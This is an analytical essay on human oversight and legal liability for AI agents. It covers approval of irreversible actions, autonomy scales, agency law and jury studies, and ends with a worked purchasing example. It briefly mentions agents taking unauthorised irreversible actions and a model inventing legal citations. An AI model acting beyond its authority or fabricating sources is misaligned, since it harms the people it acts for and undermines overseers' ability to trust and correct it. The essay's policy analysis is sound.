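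Requiring approval only for irreversible or costly actions saves a great deal of time. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated for its business customers, a 300-step task has an average of 2.4 of them. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes 24 minutes, compared with 50 hours for all 300 steps. Reviewing costly but reversible actions would add some time. A reviewer who sees only a few prompts is also more likely to stay attentive, although Yao concedes that people may get used to these prompts too.

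Under this definition, the provider has to make the limits enforceable and the deployer has to choose them, since a €500 order is large for a small office but trivial for a hospital. A firm could evade a limit on order size by splitting a large purchase into small orders, but a cap on the monthly total prevents this. It's harder to stop a firm from describing an irreversible action, such as sending a confidential email, as reversible.

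### If duties rise with autonomy

A scale of autonomy is most useful for deciding how people should supervise a system when they don't approve each step. If an assistant stops often for review, a firm mainly needs good reviewers. If it runs overnight, the firm needs alarms that reach someone who is awake, a limit on how long the system can run before checking in, and a sample of its work to inspect in the morning.

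Who should carry these duties depends on what creates autonomy. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from the agent's abilities, which suggests that the provider should be responsible for it. Anthropic describes it as something the model, the user and the product create together in each deployment. Both views are partly right, so the provider could state the highest level of autonomy its product can reach, perhaps with an outside certificate, and the deployer could be responsible for the level it chooses.

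Firms can game an autonomy scale by making the assistant ask trivial questions, and autonomy alone is a poor measure of harm. Duties based on autonomy therefore need to supplement limits based on what the system can do.

### Should the law require approval of every action?

Anthropic opposes requiring human review of each step because it would add friction, and wants regulators to focus on whether people can effectively monitor a system and intervene. Part of its evidence comes from its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the tool's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

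This shows that people could get better results while stepping in less, but not that the work was safer. Anthropic's staff also know the product unusually well. Anthropic says that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release. In law, medicine or finance, checking the output may take as much expertise as producing it, so people may be slower to stop approving each step.

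Anthropic sells agents, and approval prompts make them slower and less attractive, so its argument serves its commercial interest. But some writers who have no agent to sell agree about the practical problem. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on criminal responsibility, expresses doubt that human review can work when systems of several agents make hundreds of decisions in succession. It mentions a proposal to require review only for high-risk decisions, such as those in policing or education.

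The best reply to Anthropic is that a payment or a deletion may be over in a second, before anyone can intervene. Anthropic's argument is strong against requiring approval for every action but weak against requiring it for the few that nobody can undo. Anthropic seems to accept this in its own products. Besides the rule about confirming expense claims, it gives the example of a rule that makes Claude flag any expense above a hundred dollars. A firm can also fake the ability to intervene by putting a stop button on a screen that nobody watches. A regulator could test for this by triggering a false alarm and timing how long someone takes to stop the system.

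In Solicitors Journal, the lawyer Matthias Artzt and the AI researcher John deVadoss argue that legal duties should follow once an organisation chooses to let an agent act without prior human review. These duties would include limits, set in advance, on the agent's authority. They also want human review at clear thresholds, with a higher standard for decisions about essential interests such as jobs and housing. Lawyers who advise on AI would gain work from new duties, but the proposal is reasonable because the organisation chooses to give up review, usually to save money, and can fairly be expected to spend some of the savings on other protections.

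A firm can avoid making this choice openly by keeping a reviewer who doesn't check the steps. Artzt and deVadoss argue that oversight counts only if the responsible person has the information, authority and time to stop an action before it does harm. This standard would largely prevent that, but a regulator would have to investigate what happens in practice, which is slower and more expensive than reading a settings file.

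Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) take a stricter position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They reviewed research and marketing material on agents and compared the likely benefits and risks for fourteen values, including safety, privacy and efficiency. They concluded that risks to people grow as users give up control, and found no clear benefit from full autonomy. They prefer "semi-autonomous" systems, in which people keep some control.

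"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" defines a fully autonomous agent as a system that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints", so its position is narrower than it may sound. A coding assistant that writes and runs programs inside a locked sandbox has a predefined constraint, and the paper doesn't call for a person to approve each of the assistant's actions. It calls for reliable ways to override agents, clear boundaries, and methods to verify that agents stay within them. Anthropic could accept much of this.

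The summary table is less careful than the paper's definition, because it puts any model that creates and executes new code at the top level, where the system is in control. That would include a coding assistant whose user approves every script. An assistant that can't write code but has unsupervised access to a bank account falls below the top level, even though the paper warns that such an agent could drain the account. A ban based on writing code would therefore miss some of the harm that worries its supporters.

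Mitchell and colleagues worked at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and publishes software for building agents. A ban on some agents wouldn't obviously help its business, though a company that favours open development may have other reasons to criticise what its larger rivals sell. They mostly reason about what could go wrong and don't measure how often agents at each level cause harm. Supporters of full autonomy can reply that the benefits may also be hard to see in advance.

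A false alarm in 1980 shows the value of human judgement. American computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The case supports human control, but it supports giving reviewers independent evidence even more strongly, because an officer with only one screen and an approve button might have done much worse.

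### Who answers for an approved mistake?

Suppose an employee approves a payment her AI assistant proposed, and it goes to a fraudster. The assistant can't pay compensation, so the loss has to fall on some combination of the employee, her employer, the provider and the victim.

The law of agency deals with a similar problem among people. It determines when a principal, someone who authorises an agent to act on their behalf, is liable for what the agent does. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses these rules as a guide without claiming that software is legally an agent. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, a principal is liable for an agent's wrongful act if the act was within the agent's authority or the principal later ratified it. The principal is also liable for harm caused by their own negligence in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise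 controlling the agent.

By analogy, the employee's click makes the employer's position worse, because it suggests that the company authorised the payment. If the company gave her five seconds for each prompt, it was probably also careless in supervising the assistant. On this reasoning, her approval gives the employer no grounds for passing the loss to her.

Kolt warns against copying agency law too closely. A principal with little control over an agent is often less likely to be liable for what the agent does, so a firm could protect itself by not controlling its AI. A sensible rule has to prevent this as well as the approve-button loophole, in which a firm gets around a badly designed per-step test by adding control that does nothing.

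Kolt proposes dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. The employee can usually do little to prevent or repair it, because she can't redesign the prompt or reduce her workload and may not be able to repay a large loss. The provider could have displayed the recipient's account details more clearly, and the employer could have required a second check for new recipients.

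A firm may reply that it couldn't have foreseen what the assistant would do, and agency law generally limits a principal's liability to foreseeable harm. Kolt doubts that this limit suits systems that behave so unpredictably. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) offers a partial answer, arguing that published cases of agents taking unauthorised, irreversible actions put this kind of harm within what a deployer knows or ought to know. Incident reports are therefore useful in court as well as to engineers, because each one makes it harder for other firms to claim later that they couldn't have foreseen similar harm. If firms left out incidents in which a person had approved the action, the reports would lack the evidence needed to judge whether review works.

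Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, are more optimistic about engineering. They treat agency law as a list of harms and look for ways to prevent them in software. To buy something, an agent has to send a request through the shop's software interface, called an API, and the shop can refuse requests outside set limits. Desai and Riedl think these limits may control software better than the law controls human agents. They also want agents to explain their actions beforehand, so users can prevent mistakes, and afterwards, so users can reverse them.

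Limits at the interface can't prevent a bad purchase within the limits, and an explanation helps only if it's accurate.

Yao's approach to liability also depends on what the system showed the person using it. Yao compares someone who follows an AI system's advice to a professional who relies on a consultant. The developer bears more of the blame if the system presented a guess as an established fact, and the person bears more if they ignored a clear warning that the advice was uncertain. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, the court penalised lawyers who had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and who kept defending it when others questioned whether those cases existed.

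That result seems fair for lawyers, who had a professional duty to check the cases and could have looked them up. Applying the same standard to an employee working through 300 prompts in an afternoon would be much harsher. Yao would also count a user's choice of an autonomous mode against them only if the choice was informed, specific and in proportion to the risk. If logs are missing or incomplete, a court could assume that the missing records would have hurt the firm that controlled them.

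Oversight duties are no easier to assign when no person reviews each step. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a user's general instruction isn't enough to make the user directly liable when the system and its sub-agents chose the steps. Yao notes that the ordinary rules on defective products and inadequate warnings still apply to the provider even if the system is called a tool.

Juries may complicate any neat division. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases, such as a data loss and a fake kidnapping. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system, and 36% of them gave some of it to the AI. The researchers then explained that the AI could not legally bear fault and asked them to divide it again.

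When the AI's share of the blame was removed, the victim's or user's share rose in 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI. Some rise is inevitable because the remaining shares have to absorb the AI's, but in 27% of those answers the rise was more than proportional. The cases didn't test an employee who clicks "approve", so the study is only indirect evidence about her. Still, it suggests that some of the blame people feel towards a machine can shift to whoever was using it.

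Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for careless deployers and users, which lets a victim recover the full compensation from any one of them. Suppose a customer loses €10,000, and a court puts 60% of the fault on a company and 40% on a user with no money. If each pays only their own share, the customer gets €6,000. Under the proposal, the customer can collect all €10,000 from the company. The company might then try to recover €4,000 from the user, but the law should probably prevent this if the user is an employee who followed the company's own review procedure.

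Legislators have chosen different liability rules. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes companies that are liable for the same damage jointly and severally liable. A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault in discrimination cases involving certain automated decisions. Neither rule directly settles how much of the blame an employer can pass to the person who clicked to approve a step.

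### The purchasing assistant under each definition

Suppose an office manager approves a plan to restock the office for up to €2,000, and an AI assistant then places and pays for thirty orders that nobody reviews individually.

| What makes it an agent | Does the assistant qualify? | Provider's main duties | Office's main duties | How the office might escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No real review of each step | Yes | Show clear order details and allow test prompts | Limit spending and watch for problems, or review every order and prove it | Have someone click through thirty prompts |
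| Able to act without review | Yes, even if the manager starts approving each order | Supply logs, a stop control and lockable approval | Test the stop control and keep the logs | Buy the planning and payment software separately |
| Access to consequential actions | Yes, because it can pay | Make limits enforceable and identify orders that can't be returned | Cap the total and approve costly or non-returnable orders | Split large orders into small ones |
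| Level of autonomy | Yes, at a fairly high level while it is buying | State the highest level the product can reach | Have someone available and require a check-in if the plan changes | Make the assistant ask trivial questions |

Suppose one of the orders is for twenty toner cartridges at €45 each. They don't fit the office's printer, and the shop won't take them back. The manager saw "toner, 20 units, €900" in the plan and approved it.

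The first definition would make the office responsible for the missing review of the order, but reviewing it might not have helped if the second prompt had contained the same few words. The stop control and logs required under the second definition would help explain the mistake and might prevent the next one, but the €900 would already have been spent. Under the third, the assistant would have had to ask the manager again before buying and tell her that she couldn't return the cartridges. She might then have checked the printer model. Duties based on autonomy would have involved her again only if the order had departed from the plan, which it didn't.

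The shop can probably keep the money, since contract law generally attributes the order to the office. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches the same result under Indian law for an agent that acts as the deployer's instrument within its scope. The office might have a claim against the provider if the assistant had the printer model but didn't show it on the screen, although their contract may limit recovery. If the screen clearly showed the wrong model and the manager had time to read it, the office's claim is much weaker. The office could reasonably ask the manager to be more careful next time, but it should also test whether she would catch a similar mistake planted on purpose.
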